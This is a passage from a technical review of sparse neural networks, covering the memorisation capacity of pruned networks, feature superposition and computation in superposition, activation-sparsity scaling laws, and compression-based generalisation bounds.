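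They also tested whether an algorithm could find such masks. The algorithm starts with one non-zero weight, adjusts it to reduce the errors, and adds more weights one at a time until no errors remain. With 64 to 256 inputs, it stored more than $2\rho N$ patterns but fewer than the predicted limit. Finding the best mask is computationally intractable, so the gap could come from the algorithm, the approximation or the small size of the networks.

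A perceptron can also store patterns solely through the choice of which weights to keep. In *Learning by dilution in a Neural Network*, López and Kinzel gave a perceptron fixed random weights of $+1$ or $-1$ and allowed it only to remove some of them, which makes it a one-neuron version of a strong lottery ticket. Its calculated capacity is $0.59N$ patterns, at a density of about 32%. A mask of that density carries about $0.90N$ bits, and the stored labels account for roughly two thirds of them. Exhaustive searches with up to 24 inputs, extrapolated to large networks, agreed with the calculation.

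López and Kinzel put the storage limit at the point where only one working mask remains. Iwanski, Schietse and Bouten (1995), in *Replica symmetry-breaking in a diluted network with binary couplings*, confirmed that criterion for a related network with a calculation that does not assume replica symmetry.

No known method reaches the limit of $0.59N$ in large networks. López and Kinzel's quick rule keeps a connection if its weight agrees with enough of the patterns. By their formula, a network built with this rule stores about $0.4N$ patterns at 27% density, with 16% of the answers wrong.

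### What trained networks memorise

Experiments on multilayer networks measure what a particular training method achieves, which can be much less than the network's capacity. *SNIP* (2018), which introduced the pruning method of that name, reports that a small convolutional network with 99% of its weights removed before training quickly learned the true labels of handwritten digits. The pruned network could not fit randomly shuffled labels, although the dense network could.

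The information count predicts this failure. The dense network has about 431,000 weights, so the sparse one has about 4300. At 32 bits each, they hold about 138,000 bits, but 60,000 random labels with ten possible values need about 199,000. The mask could not encode the rest, because SNIP had chosen it using the true labels. True labels need far less storage because the images largely determine them.

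*No Free Prune* (2024) compared methods of choosing the mask by training sparse networks on very noisy data, including random inputs with random labels, and measuring the share of the training set that each network could memorise. At the same sparsity, networks memorised more with masks found by pruning after training than with masks chosen before it. The paper attributes the difference to mutual information, the number of bits of information that the mask contains about the data. This is the multilayer counterpart of the perceptron result, in which a perceptron stores more patterns with a mask chosen to suit them than with a random one. It also gives a reason for the weaker results of pruning before training, since a mask that contains little information about the data can add little to capacity. The curves resemble the usual plots of test accuracy against sparsity, which suggests a connection,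 but memorising noise and classifying new images are different tasks, and generalisation bounds based on these capacity measurements have to account for that difference.

### Where accuracy collapses

The perceptron's limit is a phase transition, an abrupt change that becomes sharper as the system grows, and theory predicts where it occurs. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, looked for a similar transition in trained networks. They used a four-layer fully connected network and a five-layer convolutional one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), removing the smallest weights in 5000 equal steps and retraining after each.

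The networks lost little accuracy until about 98% of the connections had been removed. In the fully connected network, accuracy collapsed with less than 1% of the connections left on MNIST and at about 1.2% on KMNIST, where the decline began earlier and was more gradual. During the collapse, the network no longer gave all ten answers, and the surviving weights, which had barely changed between steps, reorganised sharply.

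Pesce and colleagues describe accuracy near the collapse by

$$A\propto(p-p_c)^{\mu},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of connections left and $p_c$ the critical point. The form comes from percolation theory, which describes how a network falls apart as its links are removed. Both $p_c$ and $\mu$ are fitted to the measured curve, so the formula describes a collapse that has already been observed and does not predict where the next one will be. The fitted exponents were roughly similar across cases, but in one of the four the data were too noisy to determine them. Two small networks on two similar datasets are also thin evidence for the universal behaviour that the paper suggests. A stronger test would train the same design at several sizes and check whether the drop sharpens at a predictable density.

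Current storage limits cannot be used to predict how sparse a network can be before its accuracy falls. They concern random labels, whereas the network in the SNIP experiment learned true labels with 1% of its weights. The threshold also varies with the network, since winning tickets could be far sparser in VGG-16 than in ResNet-20.

Pesce and colleagues also tested which properties of the surviving connections matter. They shuffled the connections at random while keeping the number attached to each neuron, then trained the shuffled networks from the dense network's starting weights. These networks learned, though less well than the original, while networks with the same number of connections placed completely at random did not learn at all. Pesce and colleagues conclude that the number of connections per neuron is important for learning.

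Weak signals at the start of training could also explain the difference. The dense network's starting weights are too small for a very sparse mask, which was enough to stop Evci and colleagues' LeNet5 from learning at 98% sparsity. Pruning tends to leave some neurons with many more connections than others, and those neurons carry a stronger signal. Repeating the experiment with corrected starting weights would show how much of the difference remains.

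## Sparse activations and the features a layer can hold

Activation sparsity leaves every connection in place, but most neurons output zero on any one input. All the weights can still hold information, so the storage limit per weight is the same as in a dense network. Sparse activity instead affects how many separate properties of the input a layer can represent. There can be far more properties than neurons if only a few of them are present at once.

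### How neurons fall silent

A ReLU neuron with a negative bias outputs $\max(0,\,w\cdot x-b)$, so it stays silent until its weighted input exceeds $b$. With random weights, the weighted inputs of a wide layer are roughly normally distributed. If their standard deviation is $s$, a threshold $b=\tau s$ leaves a fraction

$$f=\mathbb{P}(Z>\tau)$$

of the neurons active, where $Z$ is a standard normal number. Half the neurons are active at $\tau=0$, a tenth at $\tau=1.28$ and a hundredth at $\tau=2.33$. A top-K rule instead fixes the number of active neurons and lets the threshold vary with the input. A mixture of experts does something similar with whole blocks of neurons.

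Activations can also become sparse during training without a rule that forces them to. *BitSparse* (2026) measured two language models whose feedforward layers use the square of ReLU. In a model with 162 million parameters, the share of activations that were zero rose from about 50% to 82% during training. In Nemotron-H, which has eight billion parameters, it averaged 92.7%.

The weights stay dense because different inputs activate different neurons. On each input, only active neurons pass a gradient to their incoming weights, and only to those whose input is not zero. If each neuron is active on a random tenth of the inputs, the chance that it stays inactive for 100 inputs in a row is about 0.003%. Nearly every weight therefore changes during training, and nothing holds it at zero. The exceptions are the weights into neurons that never fire, which can occur in very wide layers with a small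 $K$.

### More features than neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated features. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this idea with a model that squeezes $n$ feature values $x$ into $d<n$ numbers $h$ and then tries to recover them:

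$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. If the directions of two features are not perpendicular, activating one feature also produces a signal in the readout of the other, which is called interference.

The smallest case has two features and one hidden number. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through it with features that are 0 or 1 and $W=(1,-1)$, so $h=x_1-x_2$. The readout is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ for the second.

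| Active features | $h$ | Readout | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

If each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, the average error from sharing is $2p^2$. Storing only the first feature and guessing zero for the second gives an error of $p$. At $p=0.1$ the errors are 0.02 and 0.1, and sharing has the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. If the second feature's average value is guessed instead of zero, sharing is better only when $p$ is below one third. The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

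Three features fit in two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of $-\tfrac12$. When one feature is active, the other two readouts are negative and the ReLU removes them. When two are equally active, each readout is half the true value. When all three are equally active, they cancel, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

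Elhage and colleagues trained a model with two hidden dimensions on five features of differing importance. When all the features were always active, the model stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

They explain the change by splitting the loss according to how many features are active. If each feature is zero with probability $S$, then

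$$L=S^nL_0+(1-S)S^{n-1}L_1+\dots+(1-S)^nL_n,$$

where $L_k$ collects the loss on inputs with $k$ active features. With five features, two or more are active on 81% of inputs at $S=0.5$, but on only 8% at $S=0.9$. Interference on inputs with one active feature is cheap, because the ReLU removes negative interference and a small negative bias removes weak positive interference too.

The amount of space a feature occupies is

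$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension has $D_i=1$, and one in the triangle has $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)=\tfrac23$. In models with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions, including $\tfrac12$ for opposite pairs and $\tfrac25$ for pentagons. The best arrangement changes abruptly as features become rarer. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same model with equally important features and separates partial superposition, in which some features are still missing, from full superposition, in which none are.

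Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat geometry is partly specific to their toy model. A neuron that responds to several features is weak evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees makes each of two neurons respond to both features, although the features still do not interfere.

### How many features a layer can store

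A layer with $d$ neurons can have only $d$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. Two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$. If $k$ other features are active, they add noise of about $\sqrt{k/d}$ to the readout of any one feature.

Suppose a layer of 1000 neurons stores a million features, with ten active at a time. The noise in each feature's readout has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If a feature counts as present when its readout exceeds one half, a false alarm requires noise of five standard deviations, which gives an average of about 0.3 false alarms per input. With 2000 neurons, there is less than one false alarm in a million inputs. By this estimate, storing $m$ features with $k$ active at a time takes about $8k\ln m$ neurons, which grows only logarithmically with $m$.

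The estimate covers typical combinations of active features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of neurons needed under a stricter requirement, that one linear readout must work for every combination of $k$ features. This number grows roughly as $k^2\log m$. A decoder that searches for the few active features that best explain the activity needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ neurons, but it must solve an optimisation problem for each input.

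No linear readout can avoid interference altogether. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use the fact that its mean square is at least

$$\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}.$$

For 1000 neurons and a million features, the minimum typical interference is 0.032. Random directions come within 0.05% of this minimum, so a trained network can come close to it without having learned an efficient arrangement. Borobia and colleagues measured 40 published matrices, most of them from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions. All were further from the minimum than random directions, by 0.6% to 20%. For one language model, autoencoders trained on a copy with random weights came within 0.7%, which suggests that the excess reflects what the model had learned.

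Interference may also affect how loss falls as models grow. Yizhou Liu and others argued in 2025 that when a layer of $d$ neurons stores many more than $d$ features, the loss should fall in proportion to $1/d$, because the mean squared overlap between feature directions does. Shi and colleagues report a fitted exponent of 0.91 for language models, close to the predicted 1. They add that this match does not establish the mechanism, and that the toy model predicts a different exponent when some features are much rarer than others.

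### Computing with stored features

Most layers have to produce new features as well as pass on old ones. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied the simplest logical case. The network's weights encode a list of $m$ pairs of input features, and output $i$ must be 1 exactly when both features in pair $i$ are present.

The lower bound comes from a counting argument, like the storage limits for sparse weights. One network design must handle every possible list, and only its parameters determine which list it computes. The same $m$ pairs can appear in $m!$ orders, so the parameters must hold at least $\log_2 m!$ bits, which is roughly $m\log m$. If each parameter has a fixed number of bits, the network needs about $m\log m$ parameters. With a fixed number of square layers, it also needs about $\sqrt{m\log m}$ neurons. The bounds keep this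 form even if the network errs on a fixed share, less than half, of the relevant inputs.

The table compares this minimum for one square matrix of 16-bit weights with the storage estimate $8k\ln m$ for two active features.

| Features | Neurons to store them | Minimum neurons to compute them |
|---|---|---|
| One million | 220 | 1,100 |
| One billion | 330 | 42,000 |
| One trillion | 440 | 1,500,000 |

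A layer with $d$ neurons can store exponentially many features but compute at most about $d^2/\log d$ of them. One neuron could compute the AND of each pair of features, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ equals 1 only when both inputs are 1, but $m$ pairs would then need $m$ neurons.

Adler and Shavit came close to the minimum by giving each output its own random group of neurons, which they call an output channel. For inputs that each appear in few pairs, the steps are:

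1. Recover approximate input values from the compressed activity.
2. Add both inputs of a pair to every neuron in that pair's group.
3. Subtract 1 and apply ReLU, so that the group responds only if both inputs are present.
4. Average over the group, which weakens the noise from overlapping groups.
5. Compress the results and remove the remaining noise with a threshold.

Multiplying the matrices together in advance keeps every layer at $d$ neurons. Inputs that appear in many pairs need separate treatment. The full construction uses about $\sqrt m\log m$ neurons and $m\log^2m$ parameters, and its outputs are exact, so errors don't accumulate across layers. But it assumes at most two active inputs. Allowing $v$ of them requires a network larger by a factor of about $v2^v\log m$. At $v=10$, $v2^v$ alone exceeds 10,000.

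Adler and Shavit also interpret their bound as a limit on pruning. The bound counts bits, so the positions of the remaining weights count towards it as well as their values. At 1% density, a 16-bit weight and its position together hold about 24 bits, so the minimum number of non-zero weights is about a third lower than for a dense matrix. The limit applies only to networks that must be able to compute any list in the family, and Shi and colleagues caution that a real model's task may not require this.

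### Why published capacities differ

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, used a much smaller width for a task that looks harder, computing the AND of every pair among $m$ inputs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are active. To read the AND of $A$ and $B$, one averages the neurons connected to both.

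Suppose 20 neurons connect to both $A$ and $B$, and two of these also connect to $C$. If $A$ and $B$ are active, all 20 neurons output 1 and their average is 1. If $A$ and $C$ are active, only two of them fire and their average is 0.1 instead of the correct 0. Such errors stay small for all pairs at once if few inputs are active and each input connects to a suitable subset of neurons.

For a fixed number of active inputs, the width needed to compute the AND of every pair of $m$ inputs grows only like a power of $\log m$ if each input has its own coordinate, and about like $\sqrt m$ if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Adler and Shavit's formula would require at least about $m$ neurons for the roughly $m^2/2$ pairs. The results do not conflict because Hänni and colleagues' task is always the same, so the weights do not need to specify which pairs to compute. The readout selects a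 particular AND, and the width does not include the readout. In Adler and Shavit's setting, the weights must specify an arbitrary list of pairs, and the layer must output the results in compressed form for the next layer.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap between the two papers to the task, the number of active features, depth, precision and whether the count includes the readout. They show that different accuracy requirements alone cannot explain it. Borobia and colleagues distinguish approximate recovery of feature values, which always leaves some interference, from deciding whether a feature is present, which can be exact. But Shi and colleagues show that an approximate readout with errors below one half becomes exact after a threshold is applied.

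The formulas also hide large factors. Shi and colleagues calculate that, for a million inputs, the $\log^8m$ in the first of Hänni and colleagues' widths is about 25 billion. Using one neuron per pair would take 500 billion neurons, so the saving is about 20-fold before counting constants.

### What training finds

These constructions use weights chosen by hand, but Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights allows a linear readout of every AND. So finding such a readout in a trained model is poor evidence that the model computes or uses that AND.

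Shi and colleagues review mixed evidence from small trained networks on whether a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons. Braun and others (2025) trained 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 rarely active features. The network beat a baseline that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing more than 50 functions. Bhagat and others (2026) found that the training target had mixed the features together, and that the advantage vanished without this mixing.

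Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the clean task. With squared error, the network again served half the features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large mistakes much more than many small ones, the network shared its neurons, with each feature using five to seven neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 features. Borobia and colleagues found the same dependence on the loss in a set of 400 small networks. Interference was 19 to 32 times the minimum in the networks trained with squared error, and almost exactly at the minimum in those trained with the fourth power. Sparse features therefore make sharing possible, but whether training finds a shared solution for computation depends on the loss.

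### Kernels of sparsely active networks

In the infinite-width limit, a bias changes the network's kernel. Chun and Lee (2023), in *Sparsity-depth Tradeoff in Infinitely Wide Deep Neural Networks*, chose the bias for each input so that exactly a fraction $f$ of the neurons in every layer was active. The hidden weights are random and only the output layer learns, so the network is a kernel method with

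$$K(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x-b)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x'-b')\big]$$

for the first layer and the same rule for each layer above it. Without a bias, half of the neurons are active, which is the dense case here. Chun and Lee compared the best dense kernel with a shallower sparse one.

| Data and training examples | Best dense | Sparse | Dense at the sparse network's depth |
|---|---|---|---|
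| MNIST, 1000 | 93.00% (5 layers) | 93.03% (1 layer, 14% active) | 92.27% |
| MNIST, 10,000 | 97.48% (3 layers) | 97.49% (1 layer, 9% active) | 97.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 1000 | 38.10% (18 layers) | 38.14% (2 layers, 1% active) | 31.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 50.16% (18 layers) | 50.17% (3 layers, 9% active) | 46.21% |

They trace this to the kernel's eigenvalues. Apart from the largest, the eigenvalues become more equal with each layer, and sparse activity speeds this up, so a few sparse layers have the same effect as many dense ones. If a sparse network is too deep, the kernel gives almost the same similarity for every pair of different inputs, and accuracy collapses. The results show that sparsity can replace depth in a fixed kernel, but the accuracies on CIFAR-10 are far below those of trained networks, whose hidden layers learn features.

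*Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studies gradient descent on the hidden weights and biases of a network with one hidden layer, when these parameters barely move during training. Every neuron starts with the same threshold $B$, and raising $B$ makes activations sparser. It also shrinks the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the neural tangent kernel like $e^{-B^2/2}$, which on its own would slow training, but allows a learning rate $\eta$ proportional to $\lambda e^{B^2}$. Each step multiplies the training loss by at most $1-\eta\lambda/4$, and the two effects of $B$ cancel in $\eta\lambda$, so the guaranteed speed is the same as for the dense network. A similar correction restores the training speed of randomly masked networks.

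The proof needs a width of about $n^4e^{B^2}$ or more for $n$ training examples, so 1000 examples require at least a trillion neurons. Yang and colleagues also gave a generalisation bound that depends on activation sparsity. The bound depends heavily on $\lambda$, and with earlier estimates of $\lambda$ it could grow in proportion to $n$. For labels in a favourable region, they reduced the bound to a constant, which is a large improvement but does not guarantee a low error.

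### Associative memories and the brain

The advantages of sparse activity were known long before deep learning. An associative memory stores pairs of patterns in a weight matrix and, given the first pattern of a pair, returns the second. In the version David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins described in 1969, each connection is either on or off. Storing a pair switches on every connection between an active input neuron and an active output neuron. During recall, an output neuron fires if its connections from all the active inputs are on.

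In a memory with 1000 inputs, 1000 outputs and ten active neurons in each pattern, storing 6900 pairs of patterns switches on about half the connections. During recall, each output neuron that should stay silent has a probability of about $(1/2)^{10}$ of firing, so about one neuron fires by mistake. With 500 active neurons per pattern, each pair switches on a quarter of the connections, and recall stays this accurate for only about nine pairs. A sparse pattern carries 78 bits, compared with 995 for a dense one, but the memory holds about 60 times more information in total when the patterns are sparse.

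Very sparse activity makes unrelated inputs easier to tell apart, but it can also stop a network from recognising a noisy version of the same input. If 50% of neurons are active, two unrelated inputs share half of their active neurons by chance, while at 1% they share almost none. However, most neurons above a high threshold are only just above it, so a slight change to the input turns many of them off. Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi analysed this trade-off in 2013 and found that the best share of active neurons was close to 10% in all the realistic cases they examined. Chun and Lee cite related work from 2014 by Baktash Babadi and Haim Sompolinsky, who modelled the cerebellum as a random layer with many sparsely active neurons. The layer improved classification by reducing both the variation within a class and the overlap between classes.

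### Sparsely active language models

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Sparse*, fitted a scaling law for activation sparsity. Their models keep dense weights but apply a top-K rule to the input of every matrix multiplication. In the backward pass, training ignores the rule, so silent entries also receive gradients. Without this change, gradients became much smaller in the bottom layers. From models of 300 million to seven billion parameters, they fitted

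$$L(N,S)=E+\frac{B+C\,e^{\beta/(1-S)}}{N^{\alpha}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $S$ the share of activations at zero. The constants were $E=1.86$, $B=0.01$, $C=1.89$, $\alpha=0.10$ and $\beta=0.05$. The part of the loss above $E$ is the part that a larger model can remove. The fitted constants give the following changes in it, relative to a dense model.

| Activation sparsity | Same total parameters | Same active parameters |
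|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.7% higher | 1.2% lower |
| 50% | 5.1% higher | 1.9% lower |
| 75% | 16% higher | 1.1% higher |
| 90% | 57% higher | 24% higher |

Wang and colleagues put the best sparsity for a given number of active parameters at 45.58%. The rounded constants above give about 50%, so the estimate is not precise to two decimal places. At the best sparsity, the sparse model matches a dense one with about 22% more active parameters, but it has to store roughly twice as many parameters as it activates. The gap between sparse and dense models of the same total size shrinks by about a fifth for each tenfold increase in size. With weights restricted to −1, 0 and 1, the best sparsity rose to 61.25%.

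Later work has mostly measured how much sparsity models can tolerate. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, found that the potential for sparse activations in feedforward layers grows with model size across several model families. The heavy penalty in the last row of the table is consistent with that trend and with the 92.7% in *BitSparse*, because Q-Sparse restricts the inputs to every matrix multiplication, including those in attention, whereas the newer figures concern only the feedforward layers.

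## Generalisation of sparsely connected networks

A sparse network and a dense one can fit the same training examples equally well and still make different numbers of mistakes on new ones. The generalisation gap is the difference between test error and training error. The VC dimension gives an upper bound on this gap, but for a network with many more weights than training examples the bound is usually above 100%, which is too large to be informative. Since about 2018, theorists have looked for ways in which a trained network is simpler than its number of weights suggests, and sparsity is an obvious candidate.

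### Treating a network as a file

The simplest argument uses the length of a network's description. Choose a coding scheme before looking at the data, so that every network $h$ has a description of $|h|$ bits and no description is the beginning of another. A network with true error $\epsilon$ classifies $n$ independent examples all correctly with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Now accept an overall failure probability $\delta$ and give each network a share $\delta\,2^{-|h|}$ of it. The shares add up to at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network that fits the training data perfectly therefore has

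$$\text{test error}\le 1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{|h|\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied a more general form of this argument to networks of a practical kind. They trained LeNet-5, with 431,000 weights, on 60,000 handwritten digits and pruned all but 1.5% of the weights. They then rounded the rest to a small set of shared values, so that each weight took four bits, and compressed the list of positions. The formula gives these limits at 95% confidence:

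| Description of the network | Bits | Limit on test error, if training error is zero |
|---|---|---|
| All weights at 32 bits each | 13,800,000 | 100% |
| Pruned and rounded | 66,400 | 54% |
| Pruned and rounded, with an allowance for noise | 51,000 | 45% |

The last row uses PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution $\rho$. The description length becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)$, roughly the information needed to specify $\rho$ to someone who knows only a prior $\pi$ chosen before training. Zhou and colleagues added random noise to the remaining weights, which barely changed the accuracy. The description can then omit digits that the noise would obscure, saving about 15,000 bits. Their published limit is 46%, close to the simple calculation.

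The guarantee is better than random guessing, which gets 90% of digits wrong, but far weaker than the measured performance of a dense LeNet-5, which gets fewer than 1% wrong. The values of the remaining weights take only about 26,000 bits, and most of the other 40,000 bits record their positions. A random mask drawn before training can be part of the coding scheme, so it adds no bits. If a network with such a mask fitted the digits equally well, its error limit would be about 26%. Networks with random masks usually fit less well at high sparsity, so a chosen mask makes up for its extra bits with a better fit.

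Later work made the descriptions much shorter. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) reports these improvements:

| Data | Year | Compressed size | Limit on test error | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2018 | 6.23 KB | 46% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | 2022 | 0.38 KB | 11.55% | 90% |
| ImageNet | 2018 | 358 KB | 96.5% | 99.9% |
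| ImageNet | 2022 | 46.3 KB | 94.1% | 99.9% |

The 2022 method confines the weights to a low-dimensional subspace, so a few numbers determine all of them and none has to be zero. The tightest bounds in the table therefore come from networks that are simple but not sparse. The same is true of language models. In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-trivial bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B by compressing them with structured matrices and lower-precision weights, and by counting tokens instead of documents as training examples.

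Zhou and colleagues also proved that a training method that overfits must produce networks with long descriptions on average, because the network has to store information about which examples it was trained on. They tested this with a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, replacing a varying share of the labels with random ones. Removing half the weights barely reduced any network's training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. When more weights were removed, training accuracy fell faster in the networks trained with more random labels.

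One can therefore use pruning to test how much a network has memorised. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) measures the largest share of weights that can be removed at random without hurting the training loss, and derives a bound on the generalisation gap that shrinks as this share grows. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) trains a probability distribution over masks and chooses the prior using part of the training data. Using more data for the prior helped at every sparsity. The prior alone could account for the final network's accuracy, but in one case the bound on the final network's error was lower than the prior's test error.

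### Why the original network escapes the bound

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, set out the relation between the two networks explicitly. Let $f$ be the trained network and $g$ a simpler one with $q$ parameters, each of which can take $r$ values. Suppose that on every training input the outputs of $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $\gamma$. Then with high probability

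$$L_0(g)\le \hat L_\gamma(f)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\log r}{m}}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples and $L_0(g)$ is the test error of $g$. $\hat L_\gamma(f)$ is the share of training examples on which the correct answer does not beat the alternatives by more than $\gamma$.

The left side contains $g$, while the right side contains the training performance of $f$. The two networks have to agree only on the training inputs, so a network $f$ that copies $g$ on every training image and gives a wrong answer on every other image meets the condition but has a test error of almost 100%. To extend the guarantee to $f$, one also has to know how often $f$ and $g$ disagree on new inputs. If they disagree on 2% of them, the error of $f$ is at most two percentage points higher than that of $g$. One can estimate the rate of disagreement from unlabelled data, though the result is then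 partly a measurement. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) closed the gap in theory with a framework that extends Arora and colleagues' bounds to the original network.

For a linear classifier, the simpler network can be sparse. Let $c$ be a weight vector of length 1 that separates unit-length examples with margin $\gamma$. Suppose we apply the random replacement rule that El Cheairi and colleagues use for deep networks, keeping weight $c_i$ with probability $8c_i^2/\gamma^2$. With a margin of 0.1, about 800 weights remain, whether the classifier had ten thousand or ten million. The random error in the output has a standard deviation of about 0.035, so most outputs keep their sign.

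For deep networks, Arora and colleagues used a different compression. They fixed a set of random matrices with entries of $\pm1$ before training, and described each weight matrix by its inner products with them. The reconstructed matrix is dense, and its errors behave like random noise. In trained networks, noise injected at one layer fades as it passes through later layers, whereas the real signal lines up with directions that the weights amplify. Their main bound is

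$$L_0(g)\le\hat L_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{c^2d^2\,\max_x\lVert f(x)\rVert^2}{\gamma^2m}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1}{\mu_i^2\,\mu_{i\to}^2}}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the depth, and $c$ measures how much the non-linearity shrinks the signal. The number $\mu_i$ is larger when layer $i$ passes on the signal better than it passes on noise, and $\mu_{i\to}$ measures the same for the layers above it.

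Without constants and logarithms, the sum gives an effective number of parameters for each layer of a VGG-19 classifier. One late layer with 2.4 million weights counted as only 23,000 parameters, but an early layer with 147,000 weights counted as 645,000. The total is far more than the 50,000 training images, so the bound guarantees nothing about the actual error. Still, the bound moved in the right direction, and it kept improving after the training error had reached zero, while the test error was still falling. The late layers of a classifier trained on true labels also passed on the signal better than those of one trained on shuffled labels.

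### Few connections into each neuron

Bounds from file size ignore the arrangement of the connections. Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, start from an older kind of bound that multiplies the norms of the weight matrices (the square root of the sum of squared weights) across the layers. They replaced the norm of each whole matrix by the norm of the weights entering one neuron, taking the largest in the layer. Let $\rho$ be the product of these smaller norms. For a ReLU network with $L$ layers that fits its $m$ training examples perfectly, the simplified bound is

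$$\text{test error}=O\!\left(\frac{\rho}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{L\,\beta\,\log k\cdot\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\right),$$

where $k$ is the largest number of connections into a neuron and $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ the average squared length of an input. The number $\beta$ is small if the input's energy is spread evenly over its coordinates.

If a layer has $n$ similar neurons, the norm of its weight matrix is $\sqrt n$ times that of one neuron. In a tree-shaped network where every neuron combines two inputs, the older bound is larger by a factor of $2^{L(L-1)/4}$. With ten layers and 1024 inputs, this factor is about six million.

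The simplified formula holds for networks like this tree, but the theorem gives a much weaker bound for a random mask. The full version multiplies together the numbers of connections per neuron along a path through the network, and uses the energy of a single input coordinate instead of the whole input. In the tree, the product is $2^{10}=1024$ and each coordinate carries about $1/1024$ of the energy, so the two cancel. With 1000 inputs, ten layers and ten random connections per neuron, the product is ten billion, and the bound is about 3000 times looser than for the tree at the same $\rho$. The bound is tightest when neurons combine separate parts of the input, as they roughly do in a convolutional network.

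Galanti and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network with 247,000 parameters to separate two classes of small images, controlling the norms during training. With more than 10,000 examples, $\rho/\sqrt m$ fell below 1, which they call a relatively tight estimate. This quantity omits a factor that depends on depth and connections and is about seven for this network, so the full bound is looser than the value suggests. They accept that their bounds are not practical in general. The theorem does not require neurons to share weights as they do in convolutional networks, so it would also apply to a sparse network whose neurons all have different weights.

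### Neurons that stay silent

Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, derived a bound for networks with dense weights and sparse activations. If a ReLU neuron's input is far below zero, the neuron stays silent even when its weights change slightly. For that example, the network behaves like a smaller one. Their theorem has the form

$$\text{test error}\le \hat R+\frac{2K}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell_{\text{sparse}}(x_i)+\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{m}}\right).$$

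$\hat R$ is the share of training examples that the network misclassifies or classifies correctly by too small a margin, and $K$ is the number of hidden layers. The penalty $\ell_{\text{sparse}}$ is 1 for an example if any layer has fewer reliably inactive neurons than a chosen minimum. Raising this minimum shrinks the last term but penalises more examples.

The last term depends on an effective width that counts only the neurons that may be active. For digit images with 784 pixels and one hidden layer of 1000 neurons, 900 reliably inactive neurons would roughly halve the effective width and shrink the last term by about 30%, other things being equal. The reduction is modest because the effective width still includes all the pixels.

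In their experiments, the bound fell clearly below 100% only for a hidden layer of 100 neurons, with a prior centred on a network trained on 5% of the data. Wider networks had a smaller share of neurons that might be active, which may be why the bound did not grow much with width. This plausibly explains why extra neurons do little harm, but it does not predict whether a sparser network will have lower error than a denser one.

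### How much data a good mask saves

All the bounds so far start from a trained network. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Why Lottery Ticket Wins?*, instead asked how many examples training needs if someone supplies the mask. They assume that the labels come from an unknown sparse network with $K$ hidden neurons,

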